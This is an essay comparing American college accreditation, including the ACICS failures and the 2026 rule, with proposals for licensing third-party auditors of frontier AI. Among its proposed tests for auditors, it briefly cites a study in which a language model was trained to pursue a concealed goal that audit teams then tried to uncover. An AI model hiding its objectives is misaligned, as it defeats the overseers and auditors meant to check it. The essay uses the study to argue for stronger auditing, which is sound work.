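# What the accreditation of online degrees teaches about building third-party AI assurance

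## How colleges are accredited and what third-party AI assurance is

Private agencies called accreditors set standards for American colleges and accredit those that meet them. A college can operate without accreditation, but its students can get federal grants and loans only if the US Department of Education has approved the agency that accredits it. From the 1990s, accreditors had to judge online degrees using standards they had written for classrooms and campuses.

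In third-party AI assurance, outside organizations check what AI developers claim about their systems and report the results to people who rely on those systems. The field is much younger than college accreditation and is still working out who may do the checking, what they may see, and what should happen after a bad result. Accreditors have had to answer these questions for colleges, with mixed success.

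### Three approvals for one college

The United States has no central authority over its colleges (Hegji, 2020, *An Overview of Accreditation of Higher Education in the United States*). Instead, three parties share the work in what people in the field call the program integrity triad. Rounds (2025) describes their roles in *Q&A*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. A state gives the college permission to operate and holds it to the state's consumer protection laws. An accreditor judges the quality of the education. Once the college has both approvals, the Department of Education examines its finances and administration and decides whether to admit it to Title IV aid, the federal student grants and loans named after a part of the Higher Education Act.

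The department decides which accreditors it will trust to inspect the teaching, rather than inspecting it itself. This approval is called recognition. The act requires a recognized accreditor to have standards on subjects including student achievement, curricula, faculty and finances, but it lets the accreditor decide the content of those standards. In Rounds's example, the Secretary of Education could not order accreditors to require that a college graduate half its students.

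Some accreditors judge whole institutions and others judge single programs. The Higher Learning Commission accredits Ohio State University, while the American Bar Association accredits its law school. In mid-2025 Rounds counted 24 recognized institutional accreditors and 36 programmatic ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Adds Reviews of Campus Academic Freedom and Intellectual Diversity Policies* (2026) lists 34 institutional and 16 programmatic accreditors as of October 1, 2026. Much of the difference probably comes from classification, since some agencies accredit both programs and free-standing schools.

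Online teaching complicates the state's role in this arrangement. A college with online students in thirty states would need thirty authorizations, so most states have joined a reciprocity agreement, SARA, under which the home state's approval is enough. The college then answers to its home state's standards, which Rounds notes can limit what other states do for their own residents. A college must also hold institutional accreditation to take part in SARA. Oversight of online colleges therefore depends more on the accreditor than the picture of three equal partners suggests.

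### One college's ten years

The New England Commission of Higher Education (NECHE) accredits Plymouth State University in New Hampshire. In 2023 the university wrote a self-study, a college's own account of how well it meets the accreditation standards and its own mission, with plans to fix any problems. NECHE evaluated the university that fall, according to the university's accreditation page.

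Most of the people who visit a college for an accreditation review are volunteers rather than professional inspectors. Ithaka S+R's *Regional Accreditation Standards* describes teams of peer evaluators from other colleges that belong to the same accreditor. Yale's president led the team that visited Brandeis University during its 18-month review, according to The Justice's *University reaccredited after 18-month process* (2019). On campus, the visitors question faculty, students, staff and administrators about issues that the self-study raises. They usually hold an exit interview with the president and then write a report, according to *Review Procedures*, a guide from the Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA). Some accreditors add members of the public to the team.

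The commission decides, not the team. NECHE bases its judgment on the team's report and two documents from the college, its self-study and its response to that report.

In a letter of May 15, 2024, NECHE (2024) found Plymouth State in compliance and continued its accreditation, but asked for a report in fall 2026 on four areas, including whether the university was meeting its goals for keeping students enrolled. Another report is due in August 2028, and the next full evaluation is in fall 2033. In a similar letter that spring, NECHE (2024) continued the University of New Hampshire's accreditation and asked it to report on several matters, including its search for a permanent chief financial officer and its financial stability.

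A college gets a full evaluation, with evaluators on site, only once every ten years, even if it does much of its teaching online. Southern New Hampshire University, which is known nationally for its very large online programs, was first accredited in 1973. Its last comprehensive visit ran from Sunday to Wednesday in one week of September 2018, according to the university's *NEASC Accreditation Comprehensive Evaluation*. The next is due in fall 2028, according to NECHE's *Southern New Hampshire University* directory entry. Between visits, the accreditor reads interim reports and must approve any change large enough to count as "substantive."

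### How a voluntary review became a gate

Accreditors began as associations of colleges that set common academic standards for their own members. A college that stayed outside lost standing but not money. That changed after the Second World War. Veterans' education benefits had attracted many poor and sometimes fraudulent schools, so in 1952 Congress tied the benefits of Korean War veterans to accreditation by agencies on a federal list. The Higher Education Act of 1965 extended federal aid to students at large. The government needed a way to tell colleges from diploma mills and had no inspectorate of its own, so it relied on the judgments colleges were already making about one another.

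Federal student aid has since grown to more than $100 billion a year in loans and Pell Grants, the main federal grants for lower-income students, according to *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), the U.S. Department of Education's August 2026 proposal for new accreditation rules. The proposal calls accreditors "key gatekeepers" to that money. Accreditation is legally voluntary, and colleges still describe it that way, as Southern New Hampshire did in announcing its 2018 accreditation visit, but in practice a college that depends on tuition from federally aided students has to be accredited.

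The review itself changed much less. Accreditors now use the same visit from sympathetic colleagues to help a college improve and to decide whether it should have access to public money. Such a visit is a sensible way to do the first job, but less obviously the right way to do the second. Anyone designing voluntary AI audits today should expect that a legislature, an insurer or a large customer may later attach consequences to them that the designers never had in mind.

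### From correspondence schools to the 2026 rule

Online degrees are the main form of distance education, in which student and instructor are in different places and interact through technology. They inherited the market and the bad reputation of teaching by mail.

- **1892:** The University of Chicago opens with a correspondence program among its founding divisions.
- **1926:** Correspondence schools form the National Home Study Council, which later becomes an accreditor for distance education.
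- **1989:** The University of Phoenix begins to offer degree programs online.
- **1992:** Congress writes detailed criteria for recognizing accreditors into the Higher Education Act, and caps the share of correspondence teaching at colleges that receive aid.
- **1998:** Congress sets up a demonstration program that exempts selected colleges from limits on distance education.
- **1999:** Jones International University becomes the first fully online university to win accreditation from one of the regional agencies that accredit traditional colleges.
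- **2006:** Congress lifts the caps for online teaching.
- **2008:** Congress requires recognized accreditors that cover distance education to evaluate its quality, but does not require separate standards for it.
- **2020:** The pandemic pushes almost every college online. On July 1 an accreditation rule that the U.S. Department of Education (2019) had published the previous November takes effect.
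- **2026:** On October 30 the department publishes a new accreditation rule, effective July 1, 2027.

The 2026 rule, which is not mainly about online degrees, goes back to an executive order of April 23, 2025. In it, President Trump told the U.S. Department of Education to resume recognizing new accreditors, make it easier for colleges to switch accreditors, and promote "intellectual diversity" among faculty. The department says it also spent nearly $15 million in grants on new accreditors and on colleges seeking accreditation or changing accreditors.

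A committee of outside negotiators then worked through draft text in April and May 2026. On May 21 it reached consensus, which under its protocols meant only that nobody dissented. Twelve of the 14 primary negotiators voted in favor, according to the American Council on Education's *Negotiators Pass Draft Rules to Overhaul College Accreditation*. The two who abstained represented students and veterans, who use the aid.

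The department then moved quickly. It published the proposal on August 20 with 30 days for comment, received more than 7,000 comments, and answered them in just over a month (Blake, 2026, *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight*). It released the final text on October 29 and said it had made "no substantive changes" to the draft (Spitalniak, 2026, *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*). The department probably hurried partly because rules published before November 1 generally take effect the following July, as CHEA (2026) had pointed out. Accreditors may start applying the rule on January 1, 2027, but colleges face no new requirements until July, EconoTimes reports.

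Supporters and critics disagree about the rule's purpose. Nicholas Kent, the department's senior official for higher education, told reporters that accreditors had acted as a "cartel" and that the rule would focus them on student success. Critics quoted by Blake expect the administration to use the rule as leverage over colleges. Both sides assume that whoever shapes the accreditors' work has power over colleges, a power that comes from Title IV.

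The draft rule leans permissive toward online colleges. WCET (2026), a membership organization for digital learning, read it as repeatedly directing accreditors not to put unnecessary barriers in the way of new delivery models. The usual accreditation cycle may also loosen, since the department would no longer require a self-study as the means of judging quality, according to a NECHE (2026) memo on the proposal.

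### What AI assurance is

AI assurance means checking claims about an AI system or its developer and reporting the result to people who rely on it. The claim might be that a chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, that a model is hard to steal, or that a company follows its own published safety policy. Assurance is third-party when the checker is neither the developer nor the customer. An outside organization that does the checking is called an AI auditor, and its statement that a particular system or organization meets a standard is called a certification.

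*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most demanding version of third-party AI assurance. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information." This access distinguishes such an audit from a researcher's tests of a chatbot through its public website.

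Set beside college accreditation, the chain of trust looks like this:

| | Colleges | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the assessor | Department of Education | Licensing body |
| Name of that approval | Recognition | Auditor accreditation, or a license |
| Assessor | Accreditor | AI auditor |
| Whom it assesses | College | Developer |
| Name of a favorable result | Accreditation | Certification |
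| Who relies on the result | Student | User |

The word "accreditation" means different things in the two fields, which causes confusion. In higher education, an accreditor accredits a college. In AI assurance, which takes its vocabulary from product testing, the auditor is the one accredited. When Brundage and colleagues call for a "Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program," they mean something like the US Department of Education's recognition of accreditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. Several US proposals would have government license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to certify AI developers or systems. Those bodies would have a role like that of college accreditors,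 with the government overseeing them as the department does accreditors.

The top row of the AI column is also the emptiest. Colleges had assessors for decades before the federal government began checking those assessors. AI auditing is developing in the same order so far.

### What auditors could see in January 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* surveys how outsiders assess the leading AI developers. Most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Assessors can find some faults this way, but they can rarely learn the exact conditions of a company's own tests, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

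Some developers do give assessors deeper access, but the developers decide when. Brundage and colleagues describe custom contracts whose terms are seldom public, and under which the developer can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and what the assessor publishes. Plymouth State could not have negotiated such terms with its visiting reviewers, because it needed accreditation and its accreditor's procedures apply to every member. AI developers take part voluntarily, and one of the paper's four urgent challenges is to give more companies a reason to do so.

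The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines the whole organization, and at the highest level it can rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches the first level. The paper recommends that the most advanced developers reach the second soon, and says that nobody can yet carry out the third or fourth. College accreditation might not score especially well on this scale either, because colleges write so much of the evidence.

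The other weakness is that a single assessment describes a system on the day of the test, while developers keep changing the model, the software around it and the safeguards. The paper proposes "living assessments, not stale PDFs". Assessors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions failed. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fast. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and periodic deep assessments would cover slower matters such as governance.

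Some caution about the survey is warranted because several of its 48 authors work at organizations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger market for audits. But they also know firsthand what access developers grant, which makes their description of current practice more useful than an outsider's. The survey describes practice as of January 2026, and particular contracts and access arrangements may well change by the end of the year. Any single contract matters less than whether the developer still decides who gets access and what they may publish.

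### Where the comparison fails

Colleges change slowly enough that a ten-year cycle is at least defensible. The faculty, the buildings and most of the curriculum that a visiting team sees one year will still be there the next. Brundage and colleagues expect an AI audit to become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. If an AI scheme copied the accreditation calendar, then for nearly all of each cycle its certification would apply to systems that had changed since the audit. The mid-cycle interim reports and reviews of large changes might carry over, but they would have to happen far faster.

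The number of organizations under review also matters. NECHE's predecessor oversaw about 240 colleges in 2018, and the largest accreditors have several hundred members, but only a few companies develop frontier AI. Peer review works for colleges because Yale can send its president to review Brandeis without learning much that would hurt Brandeis, but a visiting team from a rival AI company would be reading trade secrets. Having so few developers also means that an auditor has more to lose if a client leaves, and that there are too few cases to test statistically whether approved developers cause less harm than unapproved ones.

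A bad online degree mostly hurts the student who enrolled and the taxpayers who helped pay for it. AI can harm people who have no connection to the product, as when someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers. The contrast is imperfect, since taxpayers did not choose the college either, but they lose only money. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that a model can cause harm even if its developer has never released it. Publishing an auditor's findings so that customers can choose better is a reasonable remedy for weak colleges, but it does little to protect people who aren't customers.

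No public fund comparable in reach to Title IV pays AI developers on the condition that an auditor approves them, so an auditor's refusal does not carry the same threat as an accreditor's. Brundage and colleagues propose writing audit requirements into government purchasing and having governments settle which AI risks insurance covers, in the hope that insurers and buyers will start asking for audits. Each measure would reach some developers, but a company that sells mainly to consumers could do without government contracts far more easily than a typical college could do without Title IV. A legislature that wanted an equally strong requirement for AI would probably have to make approval a condition of selling the system at all.

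## Deciding who may act as an assessor

The federal government has decided which accreditors to trust since the 1950s, a task now handled by the US Department of Education. The department's procedure is careful and mostly public, but for years the department kept recognizing an accreditor whose largest colleges were fighting government lawsuits over how they treated students. Anyone who plans to license AI auditors will need a similar procedure, plus a way to identify unreliable auditors sooner.

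### From application to renewal

An accreditor applies for recognition by sending the department evidence that it meets the criteria. Under the rules in force until July 2027, a newcomer also sends letters of support, including one from a college that intends to rely on it for access to federal money.

Department staff publish a notice inviting comments. They make site visits, read the accreditor's files and any complaints against it, and draft an analysis of where it may fall short. The accreditor has at least 180 days to respond. Staff then write a final analysis with a recommendation and send it to the National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity (NACIQI). The Secretary of Education and the two houses of Congress appoint the committee's members. The committee reviews the accreditor at a public meeting and votes on its own recommendation.

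A senior department official makes the decision and is not bound by either recommendation. The official can grant recognition for up to five years, continue it while the accreditor fixes problems, or limit, suspend or end it. An accreditor can appeal an unfavorable decision to the Secretary and then go to court.

The 2026 rule speeds up the review of accreditors. The U.S. Department of Education's August proposal, finalized without substantive changes, gave staff 120 days instead of 12 months to draft their analysis, cut the minimum time accreditors get to respond to 90 days, and reduced the required site visits from three to one. A new accreditor relying on start-up money will welcome the faster process, but staff will have a third of the time to check whether an accreditor does what its manual says.

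Renewal requirements will also depend more on an accreditor's size. An accreditor whose colleges receive a substantial share of Title IV aid must file a complete application every time. A smaller one can usually submit evidence on selected criteria and attest that it still meets the rest, as long as it files a complete application at least every third cycle. With five-year cycles, fifteen years could pass between complete applications.

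Staff can demand the longer application sooner if there are warning signs. The department's examples are colleges that closed without a teach-out agreement, serious complaints, rapid growth in the number of colleges accredited, and earlier findings of noncompliance. Graduation rates and lawsuits against the colleges are not among the examples, though staff may consider other evidence.

### Scope, and the step from campus to online

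The department recognizes an accreditor only for a set scope of institutions, programs and degrees. To approve doctorates, an accreditor of two-year colleges has to apply for a wider scope and show that it has suitable policies. If the accreditor has never made decisions about doctorates, the department may cap the number of colleges the accreditor can approve under the new scope, or require reports on how it decides. Before July 2020, accreditors also had to work within a region of at least three neighboring states, according to ACE's *The U.S. Department of Education’s Proposal on Accreditation* (2026).

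Since 2008, Congress has made an exception for online teaching that lets a recognized accreditor add distance education to its scope by notifying the Secretary of Education in writing, without asking for approval. An agency that had spent decades visiting classrooms could therefore start approving online degrees after sending a letter.

Reviewing an online program requires different expertise from reviewing a campus. Evaluators on a campus can sit in on a class, walk through the laboratories and talk to students they meet in the corridor. For an online program, they need to find out whether instructors regularly contact students, whether the person taking the exam is the one who enrolled, and what an outside recruiting company has promised applicants. An evaluator can be very good at campus reviews and not know what to ask about an online program. Recognition nevertheless signals to students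 that the accreditor is a reliable authority on both.

Congress added a safeguard for cases where an accreditor has expanded its scope by letter. If the accreditor accredits a college that offers distance education, and that college's enrollment grows by 50 percent or more in one fiscal year, NACIQI must review the change of scope at its next meeting. But a college that grows 40 percent a year will nearly triple in size in three years without triggering a review. The rule also depends only on enrollment, so a bad program that stays small won't trigger one either.

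AI auditors will also have to move from one deployment mode to another. An auditor who can test a chatbot for dangerous answers has some of the skills needed to examine an agent that can send email, spend money and run code. But the agent may cause harm through hundreds of actions that are each harmless alone, and detecting this takes different tests and usually different access. A general license to audit "AI systems" would repeat the 2008 shortcut.

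### What a new accreditor needs under the 2026 rule

Until now, an accreditor had to spend at least two years making accreditation decisions before it could apply for recognition. New accreditors had difficulty finding colleges willing to take part, because accreditation from an unrecognized accreditor does not qualify a college for Title IV aid. A college that needed the aid had to keep its existing accreditor and go through two sets of reviews.

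In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Education called the two-year requirement "a primary obstacle" to recognizing new accreditors. It issued a nonbinding rule that clarified when the two years begin, according to Insight Into Academia's *ED Continues Push to Break Up Accreditation ‘Monopolies’*. The rule also committed staff to deciding within 60 days whether an applicant was eligible and to reviewing a full petition in six to twelve months.

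The October rule removes the obstacle altogether. In the terms the department proposed in August, a newcomer can apply once it

- exists as a legal entity where it plans to operate,
- has adopted accreditation standards,
- has adopted operating procedures, and
- has a process for accepting applications and has received at least one, from a college or a program.

The bar for recognition is higher than news reports have tended to suggest. The department cannot recognize an institutional accreditor until the accreditor has accredited at least one college. Recognition lapses if, after two years, no college or program relies on the accreditor for access to a federal program.

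Still, the Higher Education Act requires an accreditor to demonstrate "the ability and the experience" to do the work. The department now accepts a favorable decision on a single college as experience, which is very little. A favorable decision is also less informative than a refusal, because the hard part of an accreditor's job is refusing colleges that want accreditation.

The first applicants may also have close ties to the accreditor. Five independent colleges recently founded their own institutional accreditor, devoted to "freedom of inquiry," according to The College Fix's *Five colleges form new accreditor focused on ‘freedom of inquiry’* (2026). Separate conflict-of-interest rules will apply to such an accreditor, but none of the four entry conditions bars a founding college from being the first applicant.

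In a smaller change, the department has dropped peer review from its definition of an accreditor, so an agency may send subject experts who do not work at colleges. The same change would suit AI, where a developer's peers are its rivals.

### Would more accreditors be better accreditors?

The department argues that the present accreditors face too little competition. Insight Into Academia reports that the department has recognized only four new accreditors since 1999 whose approval gives access to student aid. Colleges also rarely change accreditors. By the department's count, ten have voluntarily switched away from the seven former regional accreditors since 2020. Beltramini (2026) called the system a "closed loop" in *Department of Education Releases New Accreditation Regulations*, a statement for the American Council of Trustees and Alumni.

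The department bases its economic argument on William Baumol's theory of contestable markets, in which an established firm behaves better if a rival could easily enter its market, even if none does. The department infers that easier entry will improve accreditors even if few colleges switch.

Baumol's firms improve because they might lose buyers who care about quality and price. But the buyer of accreditation is the college, which may want a demanding reviewer for the prestige or an easy one because its students do badly. Students and taxpayers, who need the reviewer to be demanding, are not the buyers. In its August proposal, the department notes that its 2019 analysis allowed for the possibility that colleges with weaker results would find "more lenient accrediting agencies."

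The Southern Association of Colleges and Schools, the traditional accreditor in the Southeast, released draft standards in June 2026. In *Race to the Bottom Continues with Revised SACSCOC Accreditation Standards*, a post on the blog of *Academe* magazine, Rainwater (2026) argued that the association had designed the standards to compete with the Commission for Public Higher Education, a new state-run accreditor. This motive is Rainwater's inference. If the inference is right, competition made an incumbent respond, as the department predicted, and the disagreement is about whether the response improved the standards.

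Other critics worry more about the department than about the new accreditors. During his 2023 campaign, Donald Trump promised to use accreditation as a "secret weapon" against what he called the radical left in universities (Turner, 2026, *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges*). Ha, in *Accreditation Needs Reform. ED's Forthcoming Proposed Rule Misses the Mark*, a post for the advocacy group EdTrust, expects the proposed rule to weaken accountability and increase political influence. Maria Toyoda, who runs one of the large existing accreditors, said the rule could upset the balance of power and stifle innovation (Custer, 2026, *The Education Department's Push for Accreditation Reform Could Backfire*). She has an obvious interest in the outcome, as do the new accreditors on the other side.

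I would not strongly defend the incumbents' record, and the department has good evidence against it. The Higher Learning Commission accredits some colleges where nearly everyone graduates and others with graduation rates well below 20 percent. Open-admission colleges will always graduate a smaller share of their students than selective ones, but a gap that wide makes it hard to say what accreditation guarantees. But the department lacks evidence that letting in more accreditors will help. It concedes that it doesn't have the data to estimate the effect, and that earlier reforms may not have changed the number of accreditors or how often colleges switch between them.

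### The accreditor that lost recognition twice

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) started in 1912 as an association of business schools, and the federal government first recognized it in 1956. By 2016 it accredited about 245 colleges, mostly for-profit career colleges, whose students had received roughly $4.8 billion in federal aid the year before.

ACICS accredited many campuses of Corinthian Colleges, a national for-profit chain. California sued Corinthian in October 2013 over false job placement rates, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued it in September 2014. When Corinthian closed its remaining campuses in April 2015, those under ACICS were still accredited. ACICS also accredited ITT Technical Institute. The bureau sued ITT's parent company in February 2014 over its student loans, and in May 2015 the Securities and Exchange Commission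 accused the company and two executives of fraud. ITT closed in September 2016.

Besides being slow to act, ACICS put colleges on its honor roll 90 times at around the time they were under government investigation, by Miller's (2016) count in *ACICS Must Go*, a report for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

In June 2016 the department's staff recommended ending recognition, and NACIQI agreed by 10 votes to 3. The senior department official ended it in September. Secretary John King rejected the appeal in December.

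ACICS then sued, and in March 2018 a federal judge sent the case back because King had not considered evidence that the department itself had requested. Betsy DeVos, by then Secretary, restored recognition provisionally in April and fully in November. She gave ACICS a year to comply with two remaining criteria, on the competence of its representatives and on conflicts of interest. Earlier that year, career staff had reviewed a separate application from ACICS and found that it failed 57 of 93 criteria.

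The second attempt to remove ACICS took longer. In 2020 reporters found that it had accredited Reagan National University, which appeared to have neither students nor faculty. Staff recommended termination in January 2021, NACIQI voted 11 to 1 in favor in March, and the senior official ended recognition in June. The department rejected the final appeal in August 2022, more than six years after staff had first recommended termination. By then ACICS accredited only 27 colleges.

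Taxpayers paid for much of the damage. In 2022 the department canceled $5.8 billion in loans for former Corinthian students and $3.9 billion for former ITT students. ACICS is not responsible for all of that, because other agencies accredited some Corinthian campuses and the department had its own powers over both companies.

Before 2016, the department could have checked ACICS's record without an inspector or a subpoena, by sorting its own data by accreditor and comparing the results with a list of court cases. The lawsuits were public, and two of the plaintiffs were federal agencies. The honor roll was also public. The department held graduation and loan data on every college concerned, and in 2015 ProPublica used federal data to show that ACICS colleges had a graduation rate of about 35 percent, the lowest for any accreditor.

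Recognition reviews tested whether an accreditor had the required standards and followed its own procedures, but the law left the content of those standards to the accreditor. A reviewer could confirm that the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) had collected a job placement report from a college without learning that the figures in it were false.

ACICS had six decades of experience, so a requirement of two years' experience would never have kept it out, and to that extent the department is right that the requirement is a poor filter. But the case for removing ACICS rested on the results of hundreds of colleges, and a newcomer that has accredited only one college has no comparable record. If entry becomes easier, early renewals have to become stricter, but the department has made renewal less demanding for small accreditors.

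### Who would approve an AI auditor

Proposals for AI divide roughly by how much the auditor's approval is worth to a developer.

Three proposals would give private assessors a legal role. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a voluntary scheme that would protect participating developers from some lawsuits. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would write a similar exchange into law. The bill was an early version of later proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which it first called multistakeholder regulatory organizations.

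Two other schemes come from product testing and industrial standards. The EU AI Act relies on notified bodies, private or public assessors that a member state has approved to check certain products. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organizations that certify companies' AI management systems, which are the policies and processes a company uses to govern its use or development of AI.

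In October 2026 Politico published the last proposal, a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| Scheme | Who approves the auditor | Evidence | Scope | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
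| Hadfield and Clark | Government licensing body | Ability to achieve outcomes the government sets, then audits of results | The field the license covers | Selling oversight that companies must buy |
| Ball | Government body that a legislature authorizes | Technical and legal credibility, independence from industry | Frontier developers that opt in | Certifications that protect developers from liability for misuse by others |
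| SB 813, as introduced | State attorney general | A plan for auditing, reducing risks and staying independent | AI models and applications, or one market segment | Certifications that help developers defend injury and property damage suits |
| EU notified bodies | National notifying authority | Accreditation certificate, or documents proving competence and independence | Named types of AI system | Certificates that some high-risk systems need before sale |
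| ISO/IEC 42006 | Usually a national accreditation body | Documents, office assessments and observed audits | AI management systems | Accredited certificates that customers may ask for |
| Anthropic draft | Nobody | None for a license | No licensed scope | Nothing, since evaluators can work without it |

Ball's scheme is the closest to Title IV, because the certificate would be very valuable to a developer. It therefore carries the risk that ACICS illustrates, which is that a developer that mainly wants the legal protection will prefer the least demanding body that can grant it. Ball's answer is that the government could revoke the license of a body that ignored violations, and every developer that body had certified would lose protection. That gives developers a reason to avoid a careless certifier. But there are so few frontier developers that one revocation might expose two or three of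 the largest to lawsuits at once, so officials will be tempted to delay it.

SB 813 was more concrete about renewal. As introduced, it let the attorney general revoke a designation if an organization strayed from its plan, lost its independence or relied on methods that technology had made obsolete, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The last two grounds are better than anything in the 2016 recognition criteria. The weak point is initial designation, because ACICS also had plans, and a plan describes only what an auditor intends to do.

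Hadfield and Clark put the most weight on results, which is sensible after ACICS. But results arrive late, and they can be ambiguous for the harms people fear most, because a regulator whose clients have caused no catastrophe in three years may be either excellent or lucky.

The European scheme has the most careful rules about scope. An applicant has to name the types of AI system it claims competence to assess. The Commission and other member states can then object, within two weeks if the applicant has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other documents. But for most of the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, developers assess their own systems. Notified bodies mainly assess certain biometric systems and AI in products that already needed outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The act gives them no role in approving general-purpose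 models like those behind the leading chatbots.

ISO/IEC 42006 has the best test of actual work, because accreditation bodies normally watch certifiers carry out an audit before approving them. But those audits cover a company's management system, and a company with a well-run system can still release a model that helps someone write malware. A buyer who sees an "ISO certified" badge may not know that it doesn't certify the model.

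There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's approach. The methods are new, and a licensing body set up today might favor whatever the first few auditors happen to do, much as the department says the two-year rule favored existing accreditors. But no one could revoke an incompetent evaluator's license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Oddly, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped devise the scheme in the table's first row, which relies mainly on licensing. The company has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, and other terms may also change.

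### Entry and renewal tests for AI auditors

A licensing body could start with these eight tests. The first four concern entry.

1. **Make applicants find known faults.** One approved client says little about competence, as with the 2026 accreditation terms. The licensing body should give applicants AI systems with planted problems and see what they find. This is feasible: in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, and three of four teams uncovered it. The team that failed had only the access an ordinary customer would have, so the test should match the access the auditor will get on the job.
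2. **Start with a provisional license and few clients.** The two-year rule asked newcomers to gain experience while their approval was worth nothing. A cap, like the one the department can impose on an accreditor with a new scope, lets an auditor gain experience on real work while limiting the harm if it turns out to be bad.
3. **Don't count founders as clients.** Colleges can found an accreditor and then apply to it. An AI auditor should have to complete at least one assessment for a developer that did not found or fund it before it gets a full license.
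4. **License each deployment mode separately.** Accreditors added online degrees by letter. An auditor of chatbots should pass a new test before it certifies agents, as European notified bodies must name the types of system they can assess.

The other four apply once an auditor has a license.

5. **Check public records about its clients every quarter.** Lawsuits against Corinthian and ITT were public for more than two years before the department acted on ACICS. Someone at the licensing body should have the job of matching lawsuits, regulators' findings and serious incidents to the auditor that approved the system.
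6. **Read its refusals.** ACICS gave honors to colleges under investigation. The licensing body should see every unfavorable finding, every condition the auditor imposed and every case in which it changed its mind after a client objected. An auditor that has never disappointed a client needs a closer look.
7. **Give new auditors the fullest reviews, and track cumulative growth.** The 2026 rule lets small accreditors attest to much of their compliance, and the 50 percent trigger misses steady expansion. For AI, a full review after the first year and another whenever an auditor's workload has doubled since the last one would be a reasonable start.
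8. **Write removal decisions that will survive a lawsuit and an election.** ACICS regained recognition after a judge found that the department had ignored evidence, and a new Secretary then took a different view of the same accreditor. The licensing body should answer every submission in writing and publish its staff's findings before anyone decides, so that a successor who wants to reverse the decision has to explain what the staff got wrong.

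## Admitting a new delivery mode before standards exist

Even a competent assessor will eventually face a product its standards weren't written for. Until better standards exist, a regulator can refuse the new mode, cap it, try it with a few providers, or admit it under the old rules. The US government has done all four with distance education.

| Choice | Distance education | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
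| Refuse | Correspondence colleges lose federal aid in 1992 | Keeping a system off the market |
| Cap | Colleges can teach online, but only up to about half their courses, until 2006 | Limiting the number of users or what an agent may do |
| Pilot | A few colleges get exemptions from 1999 | A regulatory sandbox or a restricted release |
| Admit | Online colleges qualify for aid from 2006, and almost every college goes online in 2020 | General release under rules for earlier systems |

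### The 1992 limits

By 1992 some schools that taught mainly by mail had featured in high-profile fraud cases, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Report to Congress on the Distance Education Demonstration Programs* (2001). Vocational schools more widely had used questionable recruiting, closed suddenly and stretched out courses to collect more aid. New America's *After Intervention*, a think tank's history of the period, describes correspondence students learning largely on their own, often without a qualified instructor. Congress responded with a law that passed the House by 365 votes to 3 and the Senate by 93 to 1. Under it, a college lost Title IV aid if

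- it offered more than 50 percent of its courses by correspondence, or
- it enrolled 50 percent or more of its regular students in correspondence courses.

The law grouped online courses with televised ones as "telecommunications" courses. *Distance Education and Title IV of the Higher Education Act* (Kuenzi, Skinner and Smole, 2005) explains that the law treated these as correspondence courses once telecommunications and correspondence courses together made up at least half of a college's courses.

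Suppose a college offers 1,000 courses, mostly toward degrees and none by mail. If 499 are online, none legally count as correspondence courses, and the college can enroll any number of online students. If 501 are online, all 501 count as correspondence courses, and the college loses its aid. If exactly 500 are online, the college stays within the limit on courses but keeps its aid only if fewer than half its students are online.

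The University of Phoenix took full advantage by keeping at least one more course on campus than online. By 2003–04 it had 190,317 students in distance programs and needed no exemption. University of Maryland University College, a public institution, needed one because it had more certificate programs than degree programs, so its online students counted as correspondence students from the start. The university blamed this on a trend toward splitting degrees into certificates so that students could reach milestones along the way.

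A cap is useful only if it limits something closely related to the harm. A campus course in Phoenix does nothing to protect an online student in Ohio. A regulator would make the same mistake if it capped the number of AI agents a company could sell, but not how many people used them or what the agents could do.

Refusing correspondence colleges outright probably drove out bad schools. New America counts 860 for-profit schools that closed between 1993 and 1997, though it partly attributes the closures to new penalties for high loan default rates. Nobody can say how many of the 860 closed because of the 50 percent limits, or how many were worth keeping.

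### The demonstration program

Most distance teaching fit within the existing rules. According to *Distance Learning* (Eaton, 2001), about 1.6 million students took distance courses at 1,680 institutions in 1997–98. Few of those institutions were near the limits, but a college that taught entirely online could not get federal aid. In 1998 Congress created the Distance Education Demonstration Program to see what would happen if selected colleges could ignore the limits.

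The department received 42 applications for the first round. It rejected three on financial or administrative grounds and sent the other 39 to expert readers. Fifteen participants started in July 1999. Some were state systems or consortia, so together they covered 111 institutions. They included Florida State University, New York University, several for-profit colleges and Western Governors University, which awarded degrees for demonstrated skills and did not teach its own courses.

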